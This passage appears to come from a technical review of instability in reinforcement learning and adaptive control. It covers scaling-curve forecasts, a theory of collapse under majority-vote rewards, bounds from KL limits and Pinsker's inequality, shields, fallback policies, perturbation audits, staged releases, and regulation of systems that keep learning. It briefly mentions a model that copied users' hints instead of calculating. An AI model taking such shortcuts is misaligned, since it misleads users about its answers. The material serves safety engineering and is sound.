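The early part of such a curve may contain little information about the ceiling. Suppose R₀ is 40% and B is 1. One curve has a ceiling of 80% and reaches half its gain at 10,000 GPU-hours, while another has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half its gain at 5,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the scores are 43.6% and 43.3%, a difference that noise could easily hide. After 100,000, they are 76% and 59%.

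*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late, far beyond the computation most developers can afford. It therefore also considers a simpler rule, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time computation doubles. Both rules fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Their forecasts for mathematics and for average scores were highly reliable up to twice the computation used for fitting, but those for coding and planning, where training was noisier, varied more. A good fit to past training is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a forecast will hold. The simpler rule must eventually fail, because it has no ceiling and a score cannot exceed 100%.

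Neither rule can represent a collapse. As long as the ceiling is above the starting score, the S-shaped curve only rises. In the majority-vote experiment by Bai and colleagues, the score rose and then fell below its starting level, which no values of A, B and C_mid can reproduce. Early scores may also show no sign of a coming collapse, as in Lee and colleagues' runs with length rewards. A scaling curve therefore forecasts how far a run will get if it stays stable. ScaleRL's success shows that RL can be predictable with a carefully chosen recipe, but it does not show that RL is predictable in general.

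### Predicting collapse from the initial model

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) tries to predict collapse in training that rewards a model's most common answer, using measurements taken before reinforcement learning starts. He and colleagues had earlier found that such training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. Ding attributes the failures to the problems influencing one another through shared parameters.

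In the mathematical model, each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus. One parameter belongs to that problem alone, and another shifts all problems towards the same answer. At each update, the model answers a problem three times and the majority answer earns the reward. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability p, the average pull towards that answer is

F = p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1).

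This pull is strongest at p = 79%. Suppose half the problems prefer plus and half prefer minus, each with 62% confidence, so their pulls on the shared parameter cancel. A small accidental shift towards plus might raise confidence to 65% in the first half and lower it to 59% in the second. The pull towards plus is then 0.068 and the pull towards minus is 0.044, so the shared parameter moves further towards plus. If all problems start at 90%, a similar shift weakens the pull towards plus and strengthens the pull towards minus, so the shift dies out.

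An accidental shift can therefore grow only while many problems are undecided. Each problem's own parameter receives just 1/N of the training, so with more problems they stay undecided for longer. The total growth of the shift, on a logarithmic scale, is

Λ = c²·N·G,

where c is the strength of the shared parameter's effect and G depends on the initial confidence. G is 0.51 at 62% confidence and zero from 79% upwards.

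### Where the cross-task model succeeded

Ding simulated the model with all its random sampling and found that runs typically collapsed once Λ passed about 2.6. With c = 0.1 and 62% confidence, this threshold corresponds to slightly more than 500 problems. Ding obtained the value 2.6 by fitting these simulations, so its agreement with them is not a prediction. Ding then applied the same value to populations with mixed confidence, and it predicted the transition well even though the critical number of problems ranged from 455 to 14,700. When all problems started above 79% confidence, the answers never changed, even in runs ten times as long.

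Sampling more answers per problem raised the critical number from about 550 with three answers to about 1,560 with sixteen. That fits Bai and colleagues' finding that a larger sample delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

Even in this simplified setting, the theory predicts only the proportion of runs that collapse, not which ones. With 584 problems, just above the critical number, some runs collapsed and others with identical settings did not. Chance determined each run's outcome during roughly the first 100 passes through the problems, and the outcome hardly changed after that.

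These simulations use the equations from which Ding derived the theory, so they check the mathematics. For a harder test, Ding trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. In one version, the network's design cancelled any shift towards the same answer on every problem, and none of the 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared shift back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. Because Ding changed the shared shift directly, this is good evidence that it caused the collapses in this network.

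### Where it failed

Ding's main predictor used only the initial network, and no part of it was fitted to the outcomes of the network's RL runs. Ding measured how much an update on one problem would move the answers to the others, put these values and the network's initial confidence into the simplified model, and simulated the training 24 times. Ding compared the predictions with 924 runs, grouped into 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems.

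In 71% of the groups, the predictor was right about whether most runs would collapse, compared with 73% for always predicting collapse. It was better at ranking runs, assigning the higher risk to the collapsed run in 87% of pairs where one run collapsed and the other did not. But much of this success came from identifying the networks without a shared direction. The predictor also underestimated the risk, putting it at 46% on average when 71% of runs collapsed.

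Almost all of the predictor's errors were missed collapses, the dangerous kind. In 43 groups, it forecast stability but most runs collapsed, and the reverse happened in only one. About half of its forecasts of stability were wrong, compared with about one in 70 of its forecasts of collapse. Among networks with a shared direction, more than three-quarters of its forecasts of stability were wrong. A developer could reasonably act on such a predictor's forecasts of collapse but should not rely on its forecasts of stability.

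The theory failed most clearly on an ordinary Transformer that had reached 89% accuracy in supervised training before RL began. Its outputs were so confident that almost none of its problems counted as undecided, and G was 0.000 to three decimal places. The theory therefore predicted essentially no growth, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed. With the couplings Ding measured in this network, G would have had to be about 0.38 for Λ to reach 2.6, however many problems the network trained on.

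Ding's theory assumes that the influence of one problem on another does not change during training. This assumption failed badly in some of the other networks. In one, becoming more confident in one answer initially made the network more confident in its other answers too, but most of this protective influence disappeared within a single pass through the problems. These influences changed much less in the ordinary Transformers, and Ding concludes that such changes do not explain the 17 collapses.

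Ding considers two other causes plausible but has not separated them. One is chance imbalance in small training sets. The theory assumes that equal numbers of problems lean each way at the start, but in sets of 16 to 64 problems, as many as 69% leaned towards one answer. Such an imbalance pushes the shared parameter steadily from the start, without a small random shift having to grow first. But the main predictor already started from the network's actual answers, which included any imbalance, so imbalance alone may not explain why the predictor failed.

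The other possible cause is that a real network has many shared directions, and the theory covers only the one that moves every problem towards the same answer. Ding saw the effect of the others after adding a bonus for keeping plus and minus answers balanced. With a large enough bonus, none of 24 runs of another ordinary Transformer collapsed to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had settled on a balanced rule unrelated to the digits' sums. It is unclear how such directions would produce the lopsided answers in the 17 runs. Ding has not yet tested the predictor on a pretrained language model.

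## Limiting the size of swings while learning goes on

A developer who cannot predict a swing may still be able to limit its size. Some methods restrict the parameters or the controller's output, while others restrict how far a policy changes at each update or which actions it may take. All require some prior knowledge, and most slow down learning or worsen the final result.

### What a higher learning rate achieves

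Suppose an unknown constant load w pushes a machine off its target, and a controller subtracts its current estimate ŵ of that load. The tracking error e and the estimate then obey

- de/dt = −e + w − ŵ
- dŵ/dt = γ·e

where γ is the learning rate. The function V = e² + (w − ŵ)²/γ is a Lyapunov function for this system, because its rate of change works out at −2e², which is never positive. If the machine starts on target with ŵ = 0, V starts at w²/γ. Since e² is never larger than V, the error can never exceed w/√γ.

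*Improving Transient Performance of Adaptive Control Architectures using Frequency-Limited System Error Dynamics* (Yucelen, De La Torre and Johnson, 2013) derives the same kind of bound for controllers with many parameters. The bound divides the initial parameter error by the square root of the learning rate, so making it ten times tighter requires a learning rate a hundred times higher. To calculate the bound beforehand, the designer must know how wrong the initial parameters could be.

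For w = 10, the equations give these results:

| Learning rate γ | Guaranteed limit on the error | Largest actual error | Highest estimate (correct value 10) | Time per oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 11.6 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.93 | 18.5 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 19.8 | 0.063 |

A higher rate shrinks the error, but the estimate overshoots further and swings faster. The two equations combine into e″ + e′ + γ·e = 0, which also describes a weight on a spring. Raising γ corresponds to stiffening the spring without adding friction. At both higher rates, the oscillation therefore takes about 4.6 time units to lose 90% of its size.

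The motor or other actuator has to follow these swings. If it responds with a lag of 0.01 time units, which the equations leave out, the loop becomes unstable for any γ above 101. At γ = 10,000, the theory guarantees an error of at most 0.1, but with this lag the error would keep growing. Yucelen and colleagues warn of this danger, and of rapid oscillations that can require an actuator to move faster than it is able to.

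### Projection and filtering

*Parameter projection* stops the estimates at the edge of a range the designer chooses. In the earlier bursting example, the controller failed after noise had carried the estimate b̂ from its true value of 1 to below zero. If projection had kept b̂ between 0.5 and 2 during the drift, the closed-loop pole would have stayed between −10 and −2.5, and deviations would have kept dying out.

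Projection also makes the Lyapunov bound usable, because the initial parameter error cannot exceed the width of the range. The designer must know a range that contains the right values but no dangerous ones. This can be difficult, since in Rohrs's counterexample the dangerous values depended on a lag the designer did not know about. If damage later moves the right values outside the range, the controller cannot reach them.

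Yucelen and colleagues instead reduce the rapid part of the error that drives adaptation. The reference model normally does not depend on the plant's behaviour. In their version, it moves towards the plant by κ times the rapid part of the error, so the controller has less to correct. An older, simpler form of the method uses the whole error. In the example above with γ = 100, this form with κ = 19 removes the oscillation, and the estimate rises smoothly to 10. But the machine then strays up to 1.46 from its original target, compared with 0.93 before.

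Using the whole error can also make the remaining error so small that the controller hardly corrects a slow, persistent disturbance. Yucelen and colleagues therefore subtract a filtered copy of the error, so that the model responds only to the rapid part. The filter must be slow enough to isolate the oscillations but fast enough that slow disturbances still drive the adaptation. The method also requires measurements of every state variable and a known form for the uncertainty.

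### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control puts a filter on the controller's output. The estimate can change as fast as the computer and sensors allow, and the filter removes the rapid part before it reaches the plant. Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, tested a version that works as follows:

1. A predictor calculates the output ŷ that the reference model would produce with the current input u and the current estimate σ̂ of everything the model gets wrong: dŷ/dt = −m·ŷ + m·(u + σ̂).
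2. The update corrects the estimate at high speed using the gap between the predicted and measured outputs, dσ̂/dt = −Γ·(ŷ − y), with projection to keep σ̂ within limits.
3. The input is the command r minus a smoothed copy of σ̂, from which a low-pass filter has removed rapid changes.

The theory guarantees that the input and output stay close to those of an ideal controller that knows the uncertainty exactly, during the transient and afterwards. The designer must know a limit L on how strongly the unknown part of the plant can react to the output, and the filter must keep L times a certain *L1 norm* below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which a system can magnify the peak of a signal. In the simplest case, where the plant matches the reference model 1/(s + 1), a filter with a bandwidth of 10 radians per second allows L to be up to about 6.5, and a bandwidth of 100 allows about 52.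 A wider filter tolerates more uncertainty but also lets through faster oscillations.

Xargay and colleagues added an adaptive controller to the autopilot of a small uncrewed aircraft and artificially introduced dynamics that the design had left out. The group included developers of L1 control and Lena Valavani, a co-author of Rohrs's counterexample. In a simulation that used the real flight hardware, a conventional adaptive controller followed slow commands well. When the command oscillated at 1 radian per second, the controller burst for about 20 seconds and commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction. The autopilot limited the commands that reached the aircraft, which would probably have been lost otherwise.

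An established modification, which pulls the parameters towards zero while there is an error, restored stability when properly tuned. The L1 controller used an adaptive gain of 30,000, compared with 2 to 10 in the conventional controller, and remained stable and predictable in the simulations and in flight. However, its ordinary tracking deteriorated as commands became faster than the filter's bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second.

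Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011) argue in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, the journal version of this work, that L1 control separates adaptation from robustness. They say earlier remedies weakened adaptation to varying degrees and could not always prevent drift.

### Is L1 control adaptive?

Critics dispute how much the adaptation contributes. In *L1–“Adaptive” Control Always Converges to a Linear PI Control*, Ortega and Panteley studied a version of L1 control that measures every state variable. They found that it coincides exactly with a proportional-integral (PI) controller plus a disturbance that dies away. A PI controller is a standard fixed controller that responds to the current output and the accumulated error. They also showed that if this PI controller cannot stabilise a plant, the L1 controller cannot either.

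The equations that Xargay and colleagues used suggest why. With a first-order filter of bandwidth ω and everything starting at zero, eliminating σ̂ from the first and third steps leaves

u = r − (ω/m)·ŷ − ω·∫(ŷ − r) dt.

For the aircraft, ω was 0.6 and m was 1.5, so the input was r − 0.4·ŷ − 0.6·∫(ŷ − r) dt. The estimate no longer appears in this formula, and adaptation affects the input only through the difference between the predicted output ŷ and the measured output y. Fast adaptation is meant to make that difference small. If it were zero, the controller would be an ordinary PI controller with fixed gains.

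*L1-Adaptive Control* (2014) adds that, on a simple plant with measured states, inserting the filter into a standard adaptive controller worsens performance and robustness. The method's proponents have published rebuttals. *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* maintains that separating estimation from control allows arbitrarily fast adaptation while the system still tolerates some delay, and that a designer can calculate the performance limits in advance.

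The equivalence does not contradict the flight results, because a fixed linear controller can have a predictable transient. It suggests that much of the predictability comes from the filter, and that a designer might get it with a simpler controller. Comparing the L1 controller in flight with a PI controller that uses the gains above would test this directly.

### Starting from a controller known to be safe

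If a designer already has a controller that stabilises the plant, learning can start from there and avoid the exponential cost described earlier. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do this for a linear plant with unknown coefficients and random noise. The *linear-quadratic regulator* is the controller that minimises the long-run average of a cost, which adds up the squared deviations from the target and the squared inputs with chosen weights. Their algorithm learns such a controller in rounds:

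1. Run the current controller and add a small random signal to the input, so that the data carry information about the plant.
2. Estimate the plant's coefficients by least squares and calculate how wrong the estimates could be.
3. Choose the controller with the lowest guaranteed cost among those that would stabilise every plant within that margin of error.
4. Repeat with a round twice as long and a random signal with about 21% less variance.

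The third step prevents a small estimation error from producing an unstable controller. The designer can make it as close to certain as desired that the plant stays stable throughout and that regret after T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. The best possible rate is √T. After a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

The rate is slower because the random signal must be strong enough to limit errors in the estimates but weak enough to limit the disturbance to the plant. If the signal's variance shrinks as T^(−a), the disturbance adds about T^(1−a) to the total loss and the estimation errors add about T^((1+a)/2). The total grows most slowly when these two terms are equal, at a = 1/3, which gives T^(2/3).

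The algorithm must also be given the size of the best controller's gains and the rate at which deviations die out under that controller. If a share ρ of a deviation remains after each step, the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ)^16, so raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies that factor by 65,536. In simulations the regret was comparable to that of rival methods, so a bound this large is a poor guide to typical performance.

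Dean and colleagues say that requiring a safe initial controller is not restrictive, because a designer can use earlier experiments to find one. They also suggest starting with random inputs and no controller. This is reasonable for a plant that is stable by itself, but an unstable plant could move far from its target during the first round.

### Limits on how much a policy changes

RL developers seldom have a known stabilising controller, so they often limit how far each update can move the policy. They commonly do this in three ways.

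*Clipping*, which GRPO uses, removes the incentive to change an action's probability too far. The probability can still move further, because updates for other actions alter the same parameters. Even a strict cap on each update would let changes build up over time. If an action's probability grew by 20% of its current value at every update, it would go from 1% to more than 50% in 22 updates.

A *trust region* limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. The algorithm looks for the best update within the limit, measures the divergence on sampled situations and shortens the step if the divergence is too large. This measurement gives little information about how much the policy changes in situations that rarely appear in the sample.

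A *KL penalty* discourages moving away from a reference policy without forbidding it, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

By *Pinsker's inequality*, the probability of any event can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between them. If the KL divergence between the distributions of whole outputs before and after each update is at most 0.01, the share of outputs with any yes-or-no property, such as refusing a request, can change by at most √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points, per update. This limit applies to every such property, so the developer does not need to know which one matters. But the permitted changes add up, and after 15 updates they total more than 100 percentage points, so the bound no longer rules out any change.

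A few percentage points can also matter a lot when a behaviour is rare. With KL measured from the old policy to the new one, a limit of 0.01 allows a behaviour to rise from 0.1% of outputs to about 1.35% in a single update. If the behaviour is dangerous, this thirteenfold increase may be unacceptable, even though the change is well under 7.1 percentage points.

The guarantee is much weaker if the limit applies to each action or token separately. The update that made the walking robot described earlier fall in almost every trial had a KL divergence of about 0.0095 per step, so a limit of 0.01 would have allowed it. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, and Pinsker's bound then puts no limit on how much behaviour can change, even after one update.

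A limit on the total distance from a fixed reference policy does not lose its effect in this way, but it also limits what the policy can learn. Suppose half of the reference policy's outputs receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. A KL penalty of strength β = 3.5 keeps the total divergence at the optimum to about 0.01, and training stops improving the policy once 57% of its outputs receive the reward. Smaller steps instead make training take longer. For small updates, KL grows roughly with the square of the step, so halving Pinsker's limit requires cutting the KL of each update to a quarter, and covering the same distance then takes about twice as many updates.

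### Limits on actions

A policy that changes slowly can still be dangerous if it was dangerous to begin with. Other methods therefore check the actions themselves.

A *shield* is a program that checks each action before the learner carries it out and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. It has to look more than one step ahead, because a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit it yet but can no longer stop in time. The designer must therefore use a model of how the system responds to calculate beforehand the states from which a safe action will always be available. If the model is uncertain, the shield must also block actions that might be harmless, so the learner cannot learn whether they are useful.

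A *control barrier function* applies the same idea to continuous quantities. It is a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and the controller may not let h shrink by more than a set fraction at each step. For a robot approaching a line it must not cross, h can be the distance to the line. If the fraction is 10%, the robot may move at most 20 cm closer in one step when it is 2 metres away and 10 cm when it is 1 metre away, so it never reaches the line.

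This guarantee also depends on the model. Suppose a slope carries the robot an extra centimetre forward at every step and the model leaves this out. If the robot always uses its full allowance, it ends up 10 cm beyond the line. Moving the line back by 10 cm in the calculation prevents this, but the designer must know the largest possible disturbance, and the robot loses some of its working space.

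*Conservative exploration* limits the total reward a system can lose while it learns. Suppose an established policy earns 1 per step, an untried policy might earn nothing, and the developer accepts a loss of 10%. The learner can then try the new policy on at most one step in ten until it has evidence that the policy earns more than nothing. A thousand trial steps would take 10,000 steps in all. The developer must know what the established policy earns and the least that the new one could earn. Because the limit applies to reward, a trial can still do damage that the reward does not measure.

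Vernade and colleagues mention work that learns barrier functions from data collected in advance, but they still consider it an open problem to design exploration that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together.

### Handing control to a fallback policy

A simpler safeguard leaves the learner in control until a measurement crosses a threshold, then switches to an established policy. Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* on a simulated web service with ten servers, using recorded traffic from a large company. One job in ten took ten times as long as normal. Sending a duplicate request to another server could reduce delays but added to the servers' work. Every half second, the learner chose how long to wait before sending a duplicate, between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or turned duplication off.

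The safeguard turned duplication off when any server had more than 50 jobs waiting, and returned control to the learner once every queue had fewer than 3 jobs. Without the safeguard, delays during learning could be ten times higher than the worst delays with it.

Some runs without the safeguard never learned at all, and their queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs. Once the queues were long enough, every job took more than 300 milliseconds, so the learner duplicated every job whichever waiting time it chose. Only turning duplication off could shorten the queues. While the learner was still learning this, the queues kept growing and created situations it had never encountered, where its earlier experience was of little use. In the runs with the safeguard, the fallback policy returned the system to familiar conditions, where learning could continue.

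The designer had to know that turning duplication off would empty the queues, and that a queue of 50 was still short enough for this to work. Engineers often have such knowledge about systems they already run without a learner. It would be harder to get if no established policy could recover from the learner's mistakes.

A fallback can also keep the learner out of the situations in which it most needs practice. In a simulated video-streaming system, Hamadanian and colleagues let the learner choose the picture quality only when plenty of video was stored on the viewer's device. They gradually lowered the amount required during training. To give the learner practice with low reserves, they sometimes gave it a reading that was lower than the real amount. Early in training without these protections, the worst interruptions lasted as long as the video itself. The method avoided them without reducing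 final performance. The false readings worked because a simple formula describes how the reserve fills and empties, so the researchers could calculate what would have happened with less stored video.

Even with a safeguard, performance dropped at first whenever a new traffic pattern required the learner to explore again. Hamadanian and colleagues limited these drops by training a separate policy for each recognised pattern, so the learner did not have to start again when a pattern returned. This worked even when 10% of the classifications were wrong.

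### An adaptive controller beneath a fixed policy

Vernade and colleagues avoid further exploration by keeping the learned policy fixed and adapting only a simple controller beneath it. They trained a policy for a million steps with an actor-critic algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. After another 200,000 steps of normal running, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might. The fixed policy's performance dropped sharply because its forces no longer suited the joints.

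After the change, the robot still needed to move its legs in much the same way, so in the combined design the policy chooses target angles for the joints and a lower controller turns them into forces. With fixed gains, this controller helped only slightly. Vernade and colleagues used 200,000 steps of recorded running to fit a reference model of how the joints had responded before the change, and let the controller adjust one gain per joint to restore that response. The robot then ran well again under the original policy.

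Vernade and colleagues kept each gain between −0.3 and 0.3 and adjusted it with a step size of 10⁻⁷, because larger steps made the robot unstable. The linear reference model could not reproduce the impact of feet hitting the ground, so they also had to replace the usual tracking error with the error in predicting the next step. They reset the model to the robot's actual state at every step. With this change, they lost the stability guarantees that apply to linear plants.

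The test also favoured the method, because only the damping changed and the adjustable gains act directly on damping. A broken joint or a slippery floor might require a different gait, which the lower controller cannot create. Vernade and colleagues mention training the policy further as an alternative, but the policy would then have to adapt quickly enough without losing what it had already learned.

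## Testing a learning system before deployment

The limits in the previous section depend on knowledge that may be wrong, such as the range assumed to contain a plant's true parameters. Developers therefore also test a system before they rely on it, and what they need to test depends on whether it will keep learning after deployment.

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, which stops further training from changing its behaviour but also preserves whatever the model was doing when training stopped. In the earlier worked example, a model copied users' hints before it learned to calculate. A developer who stopped training after three updates would have released a model that copied hints on 32% of questions.

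To show that learning has settled, the developer has to compare several checkpoints and check that the behaviour stays within a set range. Sampling noise limits how narrow that range can be. If a trait appears in 10% of 500 test outputs, two identical checkpoints can easily differ by 3 or 4 percentage points by chance. A period of stable behaviour can also end in collapse, as it did in most of Lee and colleagues' runs with length rewards. Training a copy beyond the planned stopping point is a stronger check. If the copy collapses, the released checkpoint may still be good, but the developer knows that continuing to train it the same way is risky.

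An adaptive controller keeps changing after release, so a test of its current settings soon becomes outdated. Its developer has to test the learning process itself, from many starting points and under the disturbances the controller is likely to encounter.

### Repeated runs

The simplest way to test a learning process is to run it many times. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) proposes measures for comparing such runs. Some describe the spread of scores, either over time within one run or between runs with different seeds. Others describe risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The paper applies both kinds to learning and, separately, to repeated trials of a finished policy, so the measures suit systems that keep learning as well as frozen models.

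One of the risk measures uses *drawdown*, which is how far a score has fallen below its best value so far. Suppose one run scores 10, 30, 50, 60 and 70 at successive checkpoints, and another scores 10, 60, 15, 40 and 70. The second run has a drawdown of 45 at its third checkpoint and the first never has one, but a comparison of final scores would rate the runs as equal because both end at 70.

Rare collapses are harder to measure because a small set of runs may contain none. If each run collapses with probability q, independently of the others, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest collapse rate that n clean runs leave open at 95% confidence:

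| Runs without a collapse | Highest collapse rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many of the experiments described earlier used three seeds. Three successes in one setting are weak evidence of stability, since a method that fails more often than it works could still succeed three times in a row.

Comparing two methods also takes many runs. Suppose an old method collapses in three of 20 runs and a new one in none of 20. If the methods were equally reliable, all three collapses would still occur in the old method's runs about 12% of the time. With five collapses instead of three, this probability drops to about 2%.

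The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and of the right length. Twenty RL runs from one pretrained model may not be independent, because *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* found that much of the variation came from the pretrained model. Twenty runs that stop at step 400 also give no information about collapses at step 800.

A developer who releases one frozen model can discard failed training runs and keep a good one, but a developer who sells 1,000 machines that each keep learning has to accept all 1,000 outcomes. Even after 299 tests without a collapse, the collapse rate could be 1%, which would mean about ten failures among those machines.

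### Disturbing training on purpose

Repeated runs show what happens by chance under ordinary conditions. A *perturbation audit* disturbs training on purpose and records whether and how fast it recovers, so it can expose a weakness that ordinary runs would seldom reveal. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, carried out about 3,300 disturbed training runs, alongside 1,100 undisturbed ones for comparison. They disturbed four parts of the process, mostly between 20% and 40% of the way through training:

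| Part | Reinforcement learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Learning rate ten times higher for 10 steps; noise in the momentum; gradients rescaled by up to 20% | The same |
| Data | Noise in observations or actions | 5% of tokens masked |
| Parameters | Noise in the weights; one layer reset | The same |
| Learning signal | Noise in the rewards | Signs of 10% of gradients flipped; softened training targets |

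The language models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million to 774 million parameters. The RL runs used PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3 to train simulated robots. PPO limits its updates by clipping and TRPO by a trust region, and both learn only from data that the current policy has just collected. SAC and TD3 also reuse old experience from a store of up to a million steps.

The clearest result comes from Half-Cheetah, the simulated running robot that Vernade and colleagues also used. PPO, SAC and TD3 earned comparable rewards before a single spike in the learning rate, but the spike ruined PPO's training while SAC and TD3 kept learning. A developer who compared only their rewards before the spike would have missed this difference.

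Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomness protects training, for instance when an algorithm rewards entropy. This comparison gives that idea little support, because TD3 survived without an entropy bonus and PPO collapsed with one. The store of old experience may be a better explanation. After a bad update, PPO has to learn from whatever the damaged policy does next, whereas SAC and TD3 can still learn from records of good running. Repeating the spike with a much smaller store would test this. Zhang and colleagues also define a measure of how many seeds fail early but do not report it for this comparison, so the result shows that PPO can fail in this way but not how often.

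The results for rewards are harder to interpret. PPO deteriorated when its rewards were rescaled, while SAC and TD3 remained robust. Yet the same paper describes SAC and TD3 as more sensitive than PPO and TRPO to corrupted rewards. These findings could both be true, since rescaling preserves the order of good and bad outcomes, while noise can reverse it. If so, an audit that tested only one of these disturbances would be a poor guide to how a system handles the other.

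Their measure of recovery is the share of lost performance that a run regains. If a robot's score falls from 5,000 to 1,000 and ends at 4,000, it has regained 3,000 of the 4,000 points it lost, a recovery rate of 75%. They count a run as collapsed when its performance drops more than two standard deviations below its earlier level and stays there for 100 steps. They call such a collapse irreversible, but 100 steps is a small part of a run that lasts at least 50,000. The recovery time was 113 steps for flipped gradients, the most damaging of the three disturbances they compare in detail. A run that takes that long to recover could count as collapsed under their rule even if its drop in performance is a transient in the strict sense.

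Training often recovered from disturbances in its first 30%, but disturbances in the last 30% frequently caused lasting collapse. Late training may be more fragile, or the runs may have had too little time to recover, since a run disturbed at 90% has only a tenth of its length left. Extending the runs that were disturbed late would distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for warning signs of collapse. They trained a separate network on records of undisturbed runs, including gradients, losses and the optimiser's internal values, and measured how far each disturbed run strayed from the normal pattern. Runs that collapsed had strayed further beforehand. The researchers stress that they found this only in retrospect, by examining a fixed window before each known collapse, and do not claim to predict failures. Concluding that a run that strays is likely to collapse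 would be the prosecutor's fallacy described earlier. An early signal was also likely because the researchers injected the disturbances themselves, and anything that registers a disturbance will precede the collapse. One of their signals, the agreement between gradients from different batches, fell in much the same way after every type of disturbance, so it may detect the disturbance without indicating what will follow.

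An audit covers only the disturbances its designer thought of, and these audits measure recovery only by performance. A fuller audit would also measure the system's traits before and after the disturbance.

### Simulation, shadow operation and flight tests

Engineers usually move a learning system towards real use in stages, each allowing it to do more damage than the last. They begin with simulation, where they can stage emergencies cheaply. But a simulator contains only the effects its builders included. Rohrs's controllers were provably stable on the plant their designer assumed, so they would have passed a simulation of that plant. Connecting the real flight hardware to a simulated aircraft, as Xargay and colleagues did, can expose delays in the hardware, but this test still relies on a model of the aircraft.

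In *shadow operation*, the new system receives live inputs and records what it would have done, while the established system stays in charge. This tests the new system on real and sometimes rare situations without letting it cause harm. Shadow operation cannot test how the new system responds to the effects of its own actions, because those actions are never carried out.

The bursting controller described earlier shows how shadow operation can miss a serious fault. Suppose its two estimates have drifted from 1 to −0.1, which would make it unstable if it controlled the plant. While the output is exactly on target, it still recommends the input the plant needs, so its recommendations match those of a correct controller. If the output rises 1% above target, the correct controller lowers the input by 4%, whereas the drifted one would raise it by 51%. Shadow operation reveals the fault only if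 such a deviation occurs during the test.

In flight tests, the adaptive controller flies the aircraft, at first only within a small part of its range of speeds and altitudes, with a conventional controller ready to take over. NASA tested an adaptive neural network this way on a modified F-15 in the 2000s, and simulated damage by locking a tail surface. Flight tests are expensive, so few are done. The X-15-3 made 64 free flights before the one on which it broke up, and 64 successes are compatible with a loss rate of up to 4.6% per flight.

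Software developers can run many more trials by releasing a system to a few users first. But a fault that appears once in 10,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of showing up in a test of 1,000 sessions. In a service with a million sessions a day, the same fault would appear about 100 times a day.

Limited use can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways pre-deployment tests had missed when some employees were allowed to use it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

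David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he resigned, argues that the company relies too heavily on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. According to The Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's objection is strongest where the first failure could be large, because a staged release reveals a new kind of failure only after it has affected someone.

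*Rollback*, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, limits the damage only if someone notices the problem in time. In the bursting example, deviations grow as e^(50t), so an alarm set at a deviation of 0.1 leaves 0.046 time units before the deviation reaches 1. Rollback also restores the system's parameters but not its surroundings, so an aircraft that has begun to spin will still be spinning. The earlier version may also have the same weakness, as the K2 Team found with its loss spikes.

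### Rules for systems that keep learning

Product rules generally assume that a product stays as it was when a regulator or assessor examined it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes room for learning through *predetermined change control plans*, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024 on software that uses AI, the maker of a medical device submits such a plan with its application for approval. The plan has three parts:

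- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the data and the pass marks
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can introduce those changes without a new application. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, but each change must be specific enough for the maker to verify. For a device that updates in batches, this turns continuous learning into a series of frozen versions, each of which must pass a test before patients depend on it. A device that adjusts itself every second fits the scheme less easily, because it acts on its new parameters before anyone can test them.

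The European Union's AI Act has two provisions on high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, whenever someone substantially modifies the system. Changes that the provider described in the documents for the first assessment do not count as substantial.

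A provider therefore has to predict which changes learning will bring. The exemption covers changes to both the system and its performance, so a careful provider would state how far performance may drop during learning and what level it should finally reach. Neither article prescribes a method for estimating the drop.

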